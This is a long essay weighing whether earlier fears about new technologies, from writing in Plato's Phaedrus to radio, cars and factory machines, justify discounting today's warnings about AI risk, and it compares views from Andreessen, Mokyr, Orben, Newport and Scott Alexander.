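# Past fears of new technology: what the record shows, and what it implies for arguments about AI risk

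## The argument from past fears and how to test it

Many new technologies have caused alarm, and some of those alarms now look foolish. The argument from past fears is that a new technology is probably safe because earlier alarms about new technologies proved unfounded. People often make this argument in debates about artificial intelligence, usually by listing inventions that were once feared. The list in Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay for the venture capital firm a16z includes electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. A website called Pessimists Archive collects examples in the belief that looking back at old fears is the best cure for new ones.

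Michael McKenna's column in The Washington Times (2026) is a typical case. McKenna lists farming, iron, movable type, steam engines, railroads, electricity, vaccines, television and computers, among others. Each, on this account, raised concerns about its safety, its effect on human character and who would grow rich from it, and each then "made life better for all of us". The column closes with the advice to "worry less about AI". In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

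1. People voiced these fears about earlier technologies.
2. The fears were wrong.
3. The episodes are a fair sample of past warnings.
4. The risk from AI belongs in the same class.
5. So today's alarm about AI deserves little weight.

A list of stories can support at most the first two steps of the argument, that people voiced the fears and that the fears were wrong. Archives can help test whether people voiced them, since some famous quotations come from documents that anyone can read and others have no known origin. Testing whether the fears were wrong requires checking what happened next, including injuries and deaths that the retellings leave out. The stories may not be a fair sample, because people may choose them for being funny, and a warning that came true is seldom funny. Putting AI in the same class requires saying which past cases it resembles. Even if all of that holds, the argument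 still needs an estimate of how much a run of failed warnings lowers the probability that the next warning is right, which could be a lot or very little.

McKenna skips the second step by arguing that people would not have adopted the inventions if they had not made life better. Adoption shows that buyers expected a benefit, but it is weak evidence about harms that take decades to appear or that fall on other people. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and builders kept using it for most of the following century. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds tobacco and leaded petrol, two very popular products that harmed people on a huge scale.

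The conclusion also comes in stronger and weaker forms. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, James A. Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, and dismisses talk of extinction as nonsense. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the fear that AI will erode human knowledge, argues more carefully that the long run of failed predictions "should lower the prior assigned to any new instance", meaning the probability given to it before looking at its details. The same passage acknowledges that the record cannot prove the present alarm false, since AI may differ in kind from earlier tools.

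Alexander's parody of the argument is that somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, and therefore AI is a fish. The parody is more or less fair to Lewis's version, but it does not apply to the more careful version, which claims only that the frequency of past errors is evidence.

### Terms for comparing cases

The careful version of the argument uses three terms from forecasting. A *reference class* is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new case to estimate how likely some outcome is. A family planning a new kitchen might look at ten kitchens that their neighbours have put in. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that had the outcome, so if seven of the ten neighbours overspent, the base rate of overspending is 70 percent. Taking the *outside view* means estimating from that record rather than from the details of the case at hand. The family sets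 money aside for an overrun even though their builder's plan looks sound.

As Alexander points out, a list of failed warnings does not by itself establish a base rate, because a base rate must also count the warnings that came true. Using past panics as a rule of thumb would require showing that needless panics are more common than failures to worry enough, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this or could.

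Two more terms describe what became of a warning. A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on it, as when a smoke detector goes off over burnt toast. A *prevented harm* is a harm that did not happen, or was smaller, because people acted on a warning, as when the detector goes off and someone takes a flaming pan off the stove. Both kitchens look much the same the next morning, which is a large part of why past warnings are hard to judge.

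A *moral panic* is public alarm out of proportion to the threat, usually about a danger to social order or morals. For example, a town might close its only arcade after a single fight there, even though youth crime is falling. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the phrase famous in 1972 with a study of British alarm over Mods and Rockers, two rival youth groups. Later researchers listed five features of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad agreement, disproportion, and a tendency to flare up and die down quickly. Andreessen's essay stretches the term to cover any contagious belief that a technology will wreck the world or society.

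Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, notes that the people who call something a moral panic are almost always outsiders, and that the label already implies that the alarm is excessive. The label is therefore not evidence that the alarm was excessive. Nor does it mean that there was no problem, since the problem behind a moral panic may be serious, trivial or imaginary. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics. Jenkins set out to show that worry about child pornography on the internet was overblown, and came away convinced that the problem was large and neglected.

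The word "technophobia" has the same defect. Bauer (1995), in *Technophobia*, objects that it treats a person's experience of a machine as a symptom. His example is "siderodromophobia", a nineteenth-century term that covered both fevers after railway journeys and railwaymen's aversion to their work. Someone who calls those complaints a phobia is no longer asking whether the work was dangerous.

### Four questions for every old fear

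There is a precedent for putting fixed questions to each case. The editors of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* had asked every contributor to their study of known hazards the same four, among them when the first credible scientific warning came and what the responsible bodies then did or failed to do. Those questions suit dangers that everyone now accepts. Old fears that may be half legend need a slightly different set:

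1. Is there a contemporary source, meaning a document from the time of the event as opposed to a later retelling?
2. Who spoke, and how typical was the view?
3. What exactly did they fear?
4. What happened, including any measures that people took?

Marie Boran's column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) shows why a quotation's source matters. Boran writes that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that people would become "degenerate serfs". The quotations may well be genuine, but Boran names no newspaper and gives no date, so readers can't tell whether they come from a news report, a sermon or a joke. A quotation that nobody can trace is evidence about the people who repeat it, but not about what people believed at the time.

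Even a sourced quotation is evidence of a shared fear only if the speaker represented other people. Boran traces the word "Frankenfood" to a 1992 letter to *The New York Times* by Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston. The word caught on, and years of argument over genetically modified crops followed, but the letter by itself shows only that one man made a pun.

The Luddites, the English machine breakers of the 1810s, are a harder case. According to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, while the country's textile industry employed as many as a million people. Most were skilled men defending a trade that had taken them seven years to learn. The small size of their revolt does not show that few workers shared their fear, because Parliament had made breaking knitting frames a hanging offence, and joining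 the revolt took far more courage than worrying about the machines.

So a fear can be real but rare, if someone sincerely held it and wrote it down but hardly anyone agreed. If the famous warnings were mostly of this kind, they would be a poor match for the alarm about AI, which comes partly from the people who build it. Boran, who expects the alarm to fade, concedes that this is "a genuinely new development". But where leading experts of the day shared an old fear and were wrong, their mistake gives more reason to doubt present-day experts than any number of mistaken eccentrics could.

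The exact content of a fear matters because retellings tend to replace it with something sillier. Alexander was answering an online thread about how people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. But the kings' fear was that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that organising in them contributed to both the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. The kings had reason to worry, though whether those revolutions count as a harm depends on one's view of monarchy.

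A fear can also be right about the harm but wrong about how the harm happens. Many Victorian reformers believed that foul air from sewage caused cholera. The disease actually spread through contaminated water, but they were right that living next to sewage killed people, and the sewers they built to carry off the smell also protected the water supply. A historian who recorded only the theory would count this fear as a mistake, but anyone deciding whether to heed a warning cares more about the harm than the theory.

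A forecast can similarly get the size of a disaster wrong. Lewis counts a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions as a failed prediction of catastrophe, because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. That is the reported toll, and estimates that include unreported deaths are more than twice as high. Even by the reported toll, the forecaster was much closer to the truth than someone who had expected no pandemic.

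### What "it turned out fine" can mean

"They feared it and it turned out fine" covers three outcomes, and the original fear was wrong only in the first. In the first, no harm came. In the second, harm came, but society accepted it because the technology was useful. In the third, people took measures that reduced or prevented the harm.

Cars are a favourite example, and they fit both the second and third outcomes. The investor Vijay Pande (2023) wrote that few people think we would be better off without electricity or cars, and that in 30 years we will feel the same about AI. He is probably right about cars. But traffic crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so anyone who warned in 1900 that cars would kill on a large scale was correct. Driving licences, speed limits, seat belts and crash standards then made each mile safer than it would otherwise have been. Pande's comparison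 supports a claim about net benefit. It offers little comfort to someone worried that AI might cause a disaster with no recovery, because a society must survive to judge whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

Calling a technology "accepted" also leaves out who accepted it. The Luddites' grandchildren lived better than the Luddites had. But for roughly three decades before the 1840s, the Transformer article reports, British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. Economic historians call this period Engels' Pause. The workers who feared for their livelihoods were right about their own lifetimes. People who cite them as fools are judging by what happened later, mostly to other people. A writer for Brookings, another Washington think tank, says more generally that most inventions generated both good and bad results.

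The third outcome, in which people prevent the harm, is the easiest to misread because successful prevention leaves little evidence. *AI alarmism is all too human* (Pitcher, 2026) includes among past apocalyptic warnings about technology the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when their two-digit dates rolled over from 99 to 00. Pitcher worked on the problem in Britain's Cabinet Office, and explains that the predicted disasters did not occur "because we were on top of it". By that account, the Millennium Bug was a prevented harm and does not belong in a list of groundless fears. Others have since called the repairs an overreaction. Neither claim can be settled without examining systems that nobody repaired. The cost of the repairs is easy to find, which fits the European Environment Agency's observation that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while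 the costs of failing to act are harder to see and to assign to anyone.

It would be just as careless to assume that preparation prevented every feared disaster that never happened. In 1976 the US government acted against an expected swine flu epidemic. The epidemic never came, and the response led to some deaths. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as needless scares. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed with high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the risk was absent. Four cases qualified: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled.

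Two points suggest that the true number of false alarms is higher than the four out of 88 that the study found. First, its test left out alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which is clearly a false alarm in the ordinary sense. Second, Cox (2007), replying to an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that its criteria classed highly uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The study is still a strong reason not to take a critic's list of scares at face value, since a large share of the 88 were not scares at all.

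Some past fears cannot be classified as either false alarms or harms that were prevented. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares today's warnings about AI to decades of confident predictions of another world war, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's judgement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear one. No such war came, and Mueller treats the predictions as extravagant. Lewis is just as scornful about AI doom, but treats nuclear war as the one real threat of this kind and holds that dismantling arsenals has reduced it. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the treaties to find out which of them is right.

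## Three views of what the old fears show

Writers who have studied old fears of technology disagree about what to learn from them. Some think past false alarms justify discounting new ones. Others reply that modern retellings exaggerate the fears and that many of the warnings came true. Still others think the stories settle little either way. Several were writing about radio, smartphones or factory work rather than AI, and most concede something to their opponents.

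### The record justifies discounting new alarms

Marc Andreessen is probably the best-known advocate of discounting in the debate about AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) claims that every new technology that matters has "sparked a moral panic", and that the present panic is not even the first about AI. For the earlier one, he links to an article about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. He grants that "many new technologies have led to bad outcomes", often technologies that have otherwise done people enormous good, so a panic does not mean that there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that a panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate, which makes the serious problems harder to confront.

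Andreessen uses history to explain the public mood, and argues about the risks separately. On extinction, he says that an AI has no goals and no wish to kill anyone, because evolution did not shape it for a struggle to survive. It is code that people own and control, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also objects that people who predict catastrophe never say what observation would prove them wrong. Neither argument depends on past fears of technology. He agrees that AI makes cybercrime easier, and wants people to use AI for defence (Guzman, 2023). A reader could accept everything he says about old panics, reject the toaster comparison, and still worry about AI.

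Some of the people raising the alarm build AI themselves, which makes it harder to blame the alarm on ignorance. Andreessen argues that they are boasting, because calling their invention dangerous implies that it is important. He advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". He says others earn their living from the alarm. Pitcher suggests that people in the industry revive the scare whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. Such motives may well exist, but they would not make a warning false. Andreessen also has a motive, since his firm invests in AI companies.

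Andreessen takes his history from Pessimists Archive, whose editors quote his praise on their site. They also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls the collection "invaluable" for putting today's panics in perspective, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, Google Brain. Ng wondered whether statements about AI and human extinction would end up in the collection after the current alarm died down.

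The host of a podcast with the same name, Jason Feifer, makes a fuller case in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (2018), an op-ed for The Washington Post. He and a collaborator, Louis Anslow, spent years reading old warnings about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted". Feifer concluded that people have little idea how an innovation will affect the world in the long run, and that the impact is "almost never as bad as predicted". That leaves room for some harm, and he allows that today's fears about screens may prove justified.

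Feifer also offers three reasons why people misjudge new things. First, they expect a new thing to replace existing ones, when it usually exists alongside them. In the 1920s a Princeton dean blamed the car for eroding moral standards because young people could drive somewhere other than church on Sundays, but people also drove to church. Second, they mistake a change of form for a loss, as when parents whose children text instead of calling conclude that the children have stopped communicating. Third, some have a trade to protect. Drivers of horse-drawn cabs in eighteenth-century England, who got more business when it rained, mocked umbrellas as effeminate, and the American dairy industry vilified margarine.

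If these habits are general, they will affect the next alarm too, which is a better reason to discount it than any list of quotations. They explain some fears much better than others, though. Someone who expects every new thing to replace an old one will exaggerate the loss of churchgoing or conversation, but it is hard to see why that habit would lead anyone to overestimate the danger of a poison.

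There is also a practical case for discounting such fears, because false warnings do damage. Feifer cites nineteenth-century doctors who told women that novels could drive them insane and that cycling could displace the uterus. He thinks the aim was to keep women from reading and getting about. In his CSIS commentary, James Lewis expects rules based on exaggerated fear to stifle growth and hurt the less well-off more than elites.

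Most of Lewis's commentary is about why people believe in AI doom. His explanations include decades of films influenced by the atom bomb, a loss of faith in government after 9/11 and the 2008 financial crisis, and the internet's ability to spread rumours to a huge audience. He assumes the believers are wrong and doesn't argue the point, writing that the question "is not whether they are right, since they are not".

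### The economists' version

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) make the scholarly case for discounting the old fears in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The paper traces three worries from the late eighteenth century to the Great Depression: that machines would put people out of work, that machine work would degrade the people doing it, and that technological progress was nearly over.

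Serious economists worried that machines would take jobs. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer wished never to see saw mills, which would "exclude the labour of thousands". David Ricardo, one of the most influential economists of his century, at first thought machinery was good for everyone, but wrote in the 1821 edition of his main work that it was often very harmful to workers. Most other economists of the time expected the harm to be temporary. They were right about the number of jobs, because machines did not cause mass unemployment.

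Mokyr and colleagues explain why. The machines of the time could do only a limited range of things, and they created demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. More importantly, inventors also came up with new products, which led to whole industries that no economist had foreseen. A displaced weaver's child might become a telegraph operator. Forecasts of this kind lean towards gloom because forecasters can easily list the jobs that a machine will take but cannot list the jobs that do not exist yet. This source of error remains. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2 percent of its labour force to meet total demand. By 2025 that figure had proved far too low.

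The worry about degrading work was better founded. Early factories were dangerous, and employers used fines and locked gates to make workers keep regular hours. Mokyr and his co-authors note that modern critics fear the reverse, a loss of fixed hours and of the separation between work and home. They infer that workers can adapt to either. That seems reasonable, though it gives little indication of how much workers suffer as they adapt.

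The worry that progress was ending proved wrong. In 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the important laws of physics had all been discovered. But this is an odd reason to be calm about AI, because Michelson underestimated what was coming. Mistakes like his are also a reason to expect large surprises.

Mokyr and his co-authors take the fears of displaced workers seriously. Factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving after 1815, during Engels' Pause. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they say the old predictions of calamity largely failed, but the costs to displaced people were far from negligible. They find it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different", because the old machines could not reason, read or make snap decisions.

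They judge permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, partly because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse than a trading partner at everything gains by specialising in whatever they are least bad at. It implies that people will still have useful things to do, but it doesn't determine what that work will pay. They also accept that governments may have to top up some wages. Their evidence concerns work and growth. None of the predictions they discuss was that machines would kill people on a large scale, so even if every one of them had failed, that would be little evidence about that fear.

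Some politicians prefer the simpler lesson. In March 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told a summit hosted by Andreessen's firm, "I think there's too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs," according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). His precedent was the cash machine, which many people in the 1970s expected to replace bank tellers. He said that it made tellers more productive, and that more people now work in customer service in finance than when it arrived. That is a wider group than tellers, and the number of US tellers grew for decades after the 1970s but has fallen since about 2010. Vance also admitted that innovation sometimes disrupts the labour market.

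Schlott (2026) was still using the argument in late 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. Schlott accepts that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, offers history as "a helpful guide", and concludes in the rest of the title that technology makes lives better, not worse.

### Why the alarms keep coming back

Feifer explains recurring alarm mostly by human nature. The psychologist Amy Orben, in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), blames the way parents, politicians and scientists react to one another. She thinks her own discipline keeps repeating the same work, like Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to roll a boulder up a hill for ever.

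Her opening example is radio. American households owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, which many of them consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". That worry has practically disappeared, and Orben suspects that many parents today would be delighted to find their children listening to a radio play. The cycle behind such episodes has four stages:

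1. *Panic creation.* A new technology takes up more and more of children's time. Many people assume that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it, so they blame the newcomer for whatever already troubles them, such as teenage violence.
2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians gain by standing up for children, and they hand the search for answers to scientists. Senator Estes Kefauver made his name partly by investigating comic books in 1954, and later ran for president.
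3. *Wheel reinvention.* Researchers have no general theory of how media affect people, so they begin again each time. They first ask whether the technology harms children as a whole, and only later ask which children, which content and which uses.
4. *No progress, new panic.* The evidence arrives too late to guide policy. Then a newer technology appears, and everyone's attention moves to that.

This account is useful to people who want to discount alarms. If parents would worry about any new medium that occupied their children, harmless or not, then their worry is little evidence that the medium is harmful. Feifer's podcast, Pessimists Archive, accordingly told Orben's story in *What Will We Fear Next* to explain why the cycle repeats.

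Orben herself does not conclude that the worries were baseless. In her account, a fear fades because a new one displaces it, and evidence almost never settles the matter. So the disappearance of an old fear makes it look silly but does not show that it was wrong. A cartoon in Pessimists Archive's *Types of Moral Panic Papers* (2021), supposedly based on her cycle, leaves this out. It shows a row of research papers in which one review after another finds that novels, then films, then radio do not corrupt children. Orben instead describes research that was slow, conflicting and wasteful.

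She also expects truly harmful technologies to appear eventually, if they have not already. Unlike Feifer, who surveys much the same history and calls resistance a waste of time, she recommends faster research and policies that governments can adopt early and correct as evidence comes in. Her examples are nearly all things that children read, watch or play with. A panic over chatbots as companions for teenagers would fit the cycle well, but warnings about AI escaping human control did not start with parents' worries about screen time.

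### The stories are exaggerated and many warnings were right

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, doubts that there was as much panic as the lists imply. In *The Myth of Technophobia*, a WIRED article, Newport (2019) argues that popular commentators overstate how much people resisted new inventions. He begins with Plato's criticism of writing, which he calls one of the most "weaponized" examples of hostility to technology. If he is right, there is no long run of mass panics to extrapolate from.

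When interviewers ask Newport whether worry about smartphones is one more moral panic, he lays out the argument behind the question: some technologies worried people and turned out harmless, smartphones worry people, so smartphones will turn out harmless. This argument works only if every technology that worried people turned out harmless. Newport's counterexamples are nuclear weapons and unregulated industrial food, which people had good reason to worry about, and television, which changed American social life much as its critics had warned. These examples refute the claim that new technologies always turn out fine, but not the weaker claim that they usually do.

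In *On Thomas Edison, Technophobia, and Social Media Criticism*, Newport separates fear of technology from criticism of it. Many opponents of electricity in Edison's day did not understand it, found it almost occult, and rejected it altogether. Newport, who trained in computer networks at MIT, loves the internet but dislikes how a few giant companies run social media. He compares himself to Edison, who fought George Westinghouse over whether cities should use direct or alternating current. Newport admits that Edison was wrong, but nobody thought Edison was afraid of electricity. Some of the people who warn about AI have likewise spent their careers building it. Andreessen can't plausibly say they don't understand it, so he has to question their motives.

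Bauer, who objects to "technophobia" as a diagnosis, also observes that people keep reviving the concept to explain away the latest resistance. The dismissals are therefore about as repetitive as the alarms. In the American debate over nuclear power, some commentators spoke of "nuclear phobia" and argued that media images had nearly halted the industry by stirring unconscious fears. People also had a plainer reason to be afraid, since a reactor at Three Mile Island had partly melted down in 1979.

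The pseudonymous blogger algon33 goes further in *The Doomers Were Right*, a post from October 2025 responding to people such as Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, who has compared fears of AI doom to old fears of coffee. Algon33 argues that critics correctly predicted that television would damage reading, coffee houses would upset the social order, machines would cost textile workers their jobs and books would weaken memory. Algon33 also includes a fear that wasn't about technology, noting that opponents of easier divorce correctly predicted more divorce.

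Algon33 does not say that the warnings were wholly correct, or that anyone should have obeyed them. The people who gave them got many details wrong, and some of the dangers they described never came. They also underestimated the benefits, which algon33 thinks were large enough to make the changes worthwhile. But the people who make that judgement grew up after the change. Someone from a society that recited poems from memory and sang together for entertainment might find modern life sadly poor, and would not be factually wrong.

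Some of the post's examples are weak. Algon33 gives no evidence that television and the internet destroyed the ability to read complex works. Critics of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons feared that players would consort with devils, and algon33 counts this as vindicated because hardly anyone now is shocked by a devil as the hero of a story. By that standard, almost any warning comes true if things change in a way its author would have disliked. The textile workers are a much better example. Their fear was specific, and Mokyr and colleagues, who think the general fear of unemployment was mistaken, agree that the weavers lost their trade.

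### The stories settle little either way

In his Astral Codex Ten essay on the "coffeepocalypse", his name for the argument from old fears of coffee, Scott Alexander mostly tries to work out what people who use the argument could mean. He doubts they mean that most technologies don't go wrong, because people argue the same way about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. He also doubts they mean that predictions of doom have a very poor record because the world has never ended. He points out that people who warned of overpopulation expected many deaths, not the end of the world, and that many warnings of mass death have come true, such as those about the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

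Alexander then notices that his own side does something similar. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard saw how one could work. Alexander had enjoyed this as a warning against declaring superintelligent AI impossible. But the story shows only that people were once wrong to call something impossible. At best it is a reminder that confident people make mistakes, which refutes only someone who is completely certain. It gives no reason to expect superintelligent AI, just as one person's lottery win gives no one else a reason to expect to win.

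A third possibility is that the coffee story is meant to remind the listener of video games, marijuana and other scares that came to nothing. But someone else can just as easily recall tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander adds that talk of bias has the same defect. One person says that humans tend to worry too much, another that they ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix, and deciding between them requires the count that nobody has made. He admits that insisting on such a count would rule out more than 90 percent of all discussion. That seems a good reason not to insist on it too strictly, since people do learn from experience without keeping statistics.

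Alexander's last attempt treats the coffee story as one piece of evidence among many. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because Russia has good tanks. The tanks don't prove this, but they should move an undecided listener slightly if the speaker came across the fact by chance. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, the listener learns only that Russia has at least one, which was obvious beforehand. Likewise, someone who picks an old fear because it was silly shows only that at least one past fear was silly. Alexander would give little weight even to a fair sample of past fears, because he thinks we have far better evidence about what is dangerous.

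L. M. Sacasas, a writer on technology, came to a similar conclusion from a debate about smartphones. In The Frailest Thing's *How (Not) to Learn From the History of Technology*, he answers a Wired article by Zachary Karabell that listed familiar alarms, from Plato to the video game Grand Theft Auto. Sacasas sincerely asks, "What's the point?" The point cannot be to dismiss present warnings, since Karabell himself grants that a run of harmless outcomes does not guarantee that the next one will be harmless.

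Sacasas also asks how anyone can tell that the earlier outcomes were harmless, and whether "mere survival" is the bar. Karabell concedes that the old complaints were often accurate and that people merely stopped minding. Sacasas thinks this may reflect modern insensitivity more than the anxieties of the people who complained. He thinks critics deserve part of the credit where things did turn out well, so writers who expect society to right itself after early turbulence should welcome criticism, though in his experience it only annoys them.

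The most useful part of Sacasas's essay is probably its opening request that people like Karabell say what sort of concern they would accept as legitimate. Someone who answers every warning with the same list of old fears can't tell a good warning from a bad one, and would have answered the warnings about asbestos the same way. Sacasas is less convincing when he says that today's concern differs from the old ones because the technologies are different. Any two technologies are different, so if that were enough to set the old fears aside, nobody could learn anything from the past.

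He does find some use for history. In *AI has sparked anxiety*, for the American radio network NPR, Hale and Raney (2026) present him as looking to earlier generations as a model for how people can manage their anxiety about AI. One can learn from how people coped with their fears without deciding whether the fears were correct.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about whether the warnings came true, and much of that depends on how one reads them. Feifer asks whether the results were as bad as predicted and finds that they almost never were, while algon33 asks whether the predicted change took place and finds that it usually did. Both can be right about the same episode. If a critic said that coffee houses would destroy society and they only helped some rebels to organise, Feifer can count the warning as wrong and algon33 can count it as right. What the critics wrote and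 what then happened matter more here than either count, and for writing, printing, railways and electricity, there are documents to check.

They also disagree about the sample. Feifer and Anslow studied innovations that people now take for granted, so a technology that killed its users and was withdrawn had little chance of being included. Pessimists Archive has the same limitation, since Ng praises it for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations". In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Newport's three counterexamples are no fairer a sample, since he chose them because they went badly. Mokyr and his co-authors used a better one. They followed one question through a century and a half of economic writing and reported both the predictions that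 held up and those that failed, though they looked almost entirely at Britain and the United States.

The views also differ on class, meaning which past cases AI resembles. Orben thinks each new technology has more in common with its predecessors than not, however novel it looks, while Sacasas thinks the differences in power and scale are obvious. *Technological Progress Anxiety*, an apparently anonymous Equitable Growth reply to Mokyr and his co-authors, argues for a break with the past. Earlier machines took over work done by human backs, eyes and hands, and people moved on to work that needed brains. Now machines are taking over that work too, which leaves people less to move on to.

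Andreessen seems to describe AI inconsistently. He calls it "a computer program like any other" when he discusses its dangers, and treats the old panics as precedents, but when he discusses its benefits he says it may be the most important thing civilisation has ever created, probably more important than electricity. If it is more important than electricity, electricity is an uncertain guide to its dangers as well as its benefits.

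People who accept the record still disagree about how much weight to give it. Mokyr and his co-authors give two centuries of failed predictions enough weight to call the worst outcomes for workers highly unlikely, while Alexander would barely adjust his estimate. People who agree on the estimate can still disagree about what to do, because they fear different mistakes. Lewis worries about needless rules that make everyone poorer, while Orben worries about waiting. She cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

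## Writing: what Plato's Phaedrus says

Lists of past fears of new technology often start with writing. The usual story is that Socrates opposed it because it would ruin people's memory. History of Information's *Socrates on the Invention of Writing* is a typical retelling and adds that he blamed writing for letting people pretend to understand. Ellopos' *Ask the Writers*, a website of classical texts, puts the heading "Books can be your worst enemies" above the passage.

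In the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue Plato wrote around 370 BC, Socrates and his friend Phaedrus sit in the countryside outside Athens and discuss what makes a speech good. Near the end, Socrates turns to writing and makes his case against it (274b–277a in the standard numbering).

### The passage step by step

Socrates begins with a tale about Egypt. The god Theuth, who has invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, dice and writing, brings his inventions to King Thamus and urges him to share them with the Egyptians. Thamus says much for and against each one. When they come to writing, Theuth promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories.

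Thamus replies that the person who invents an art is not the right person to judge whether it will help or harm its users. He says that Theuth is the father of writing and that his affection for it has misled him. Thamus predicts that learners will stop exercising their memories because they will trust marks outside themselves. He tells Theuth that he has found "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding", in Harold Fowler's 1914 translation of Plato's *Phaedrus*. Thamus also predicts that pupils will read a great deal without a teacher, so they will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant, and that they will be "hard to get along with".

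Phaedrus does not believe the story. "Socrates, you easily make up stories of Egypt or any country you please," he says. Socrates doesn't insist that it happened. He answers that people in simpler times would listen to an oak or a rock if it told the truth, but Phaedrus wants to know who is speaking and where he comes from. Phaedrus accepts the rebuke and agrees with the king.

Socrates then adds his own complaint, that written words are like painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text gives the same answer every time. It also reaches everyone, including people who have no use for it, and its author has to defend it when a reader abuses it. He concludes that written words are useful only for reminding someone who already knows the subject.

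Socrates finally compares writing with farming. For the festival of Adonis, Greek women sowed seeds in shallow pots, where the plants shot up within days and soon withered. Socrates says a sensible farmer might do this for fun, but would sow the seed he cared about in proper soil and wait months for the crop. He likewise expects someone who understands justice or goodness to write, both for amusement and to store up reminders for a forgetful old age. But that person's serious work is to find a suitable pupil and plant ideas through discussion, so that the pupil can defend them and pass them on.

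### What complicates the story

The historical Socrates left no writings, and the Socrates of the dialogues is a character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) warns that Plato may or may not have shared the character's views. King Thamus is a character in a story that this Socrates tells, so his speech cannot simply be reported as the opinion of a real man. The criticism is not a joke, though, since Socrates calls the king's words a prophecy and nobody in the dialogue disputes them.

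Plato made his criticism of writing in a written work, and he wrote a great deal. The criticism may apply to his own dialogues, or they may be partly or wholly exempt because a written conversation at least contains questions and answers. The encyclopedia entry lists these possibilities and notes that scholars still disagree.

Socrates asks what distinguishes good writing from bad, not whether people should write at all. *Rhetoric and Philosophy in Plato's Phaedrus* (2010), an article in the journal *Greece & Rome*, draws attention to this question, which he poses at 258d and soon widens to cover spoken speeches. He sees nothing shameful in writing speeches, only in writing or speaking badly.

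Writing was already an old technology when Plato wrote the *Phaedrus*. The Greeks had used a script called Linear B from about 1600 to 1100 BC and then lost it, as Létoublon (2014) recounts in *Orality and Literacy*. They were writing in an alphabet by about 740 BC, so by Plato's time it was nearly four centuries old, roughly as old as newspapers are now. His generation was still arguing about how far teachers and public speakers should rely on written texts.

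### Four readings

Some readers take the criticism at face value. *Plato's Critique of Writing in the Phaedrus* (2014), a short commentary, holds that Plato thought writing could convey opinion but never the truth. The *Seventh Letter* supports this reading. In it Plato, or someone writing in his name, says that no book can contain his teaching, and that the knowledge flashes in the soul after long discussion between teacher and student. But many scholars doubt that Plato wrote the letter, and its author distrusts spoken words as well as written ones, so it is weak evidence that Plato feared writing in particular.

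Other readers think that Socrates was defending live argument, in which people test a claim by question and answer. CriticaLink's *Guide to Sections 274 B*, a study guide from the University of Hawaii, connects this with his belief that learners recollect knowledge from within themselves, which a good questioner can help them do but a page cannot. A remark just after the passage, at 277e, strongly supports this reading. Socrates makes the same complaint there about rhapsodes, the professional reciters of poetry, who speak aloud but aim only to convince and take no questions. If recited poetry fails for the same reason as a book, the fault lies in one-way communication, and a modern lecture with no time for questions would share it.

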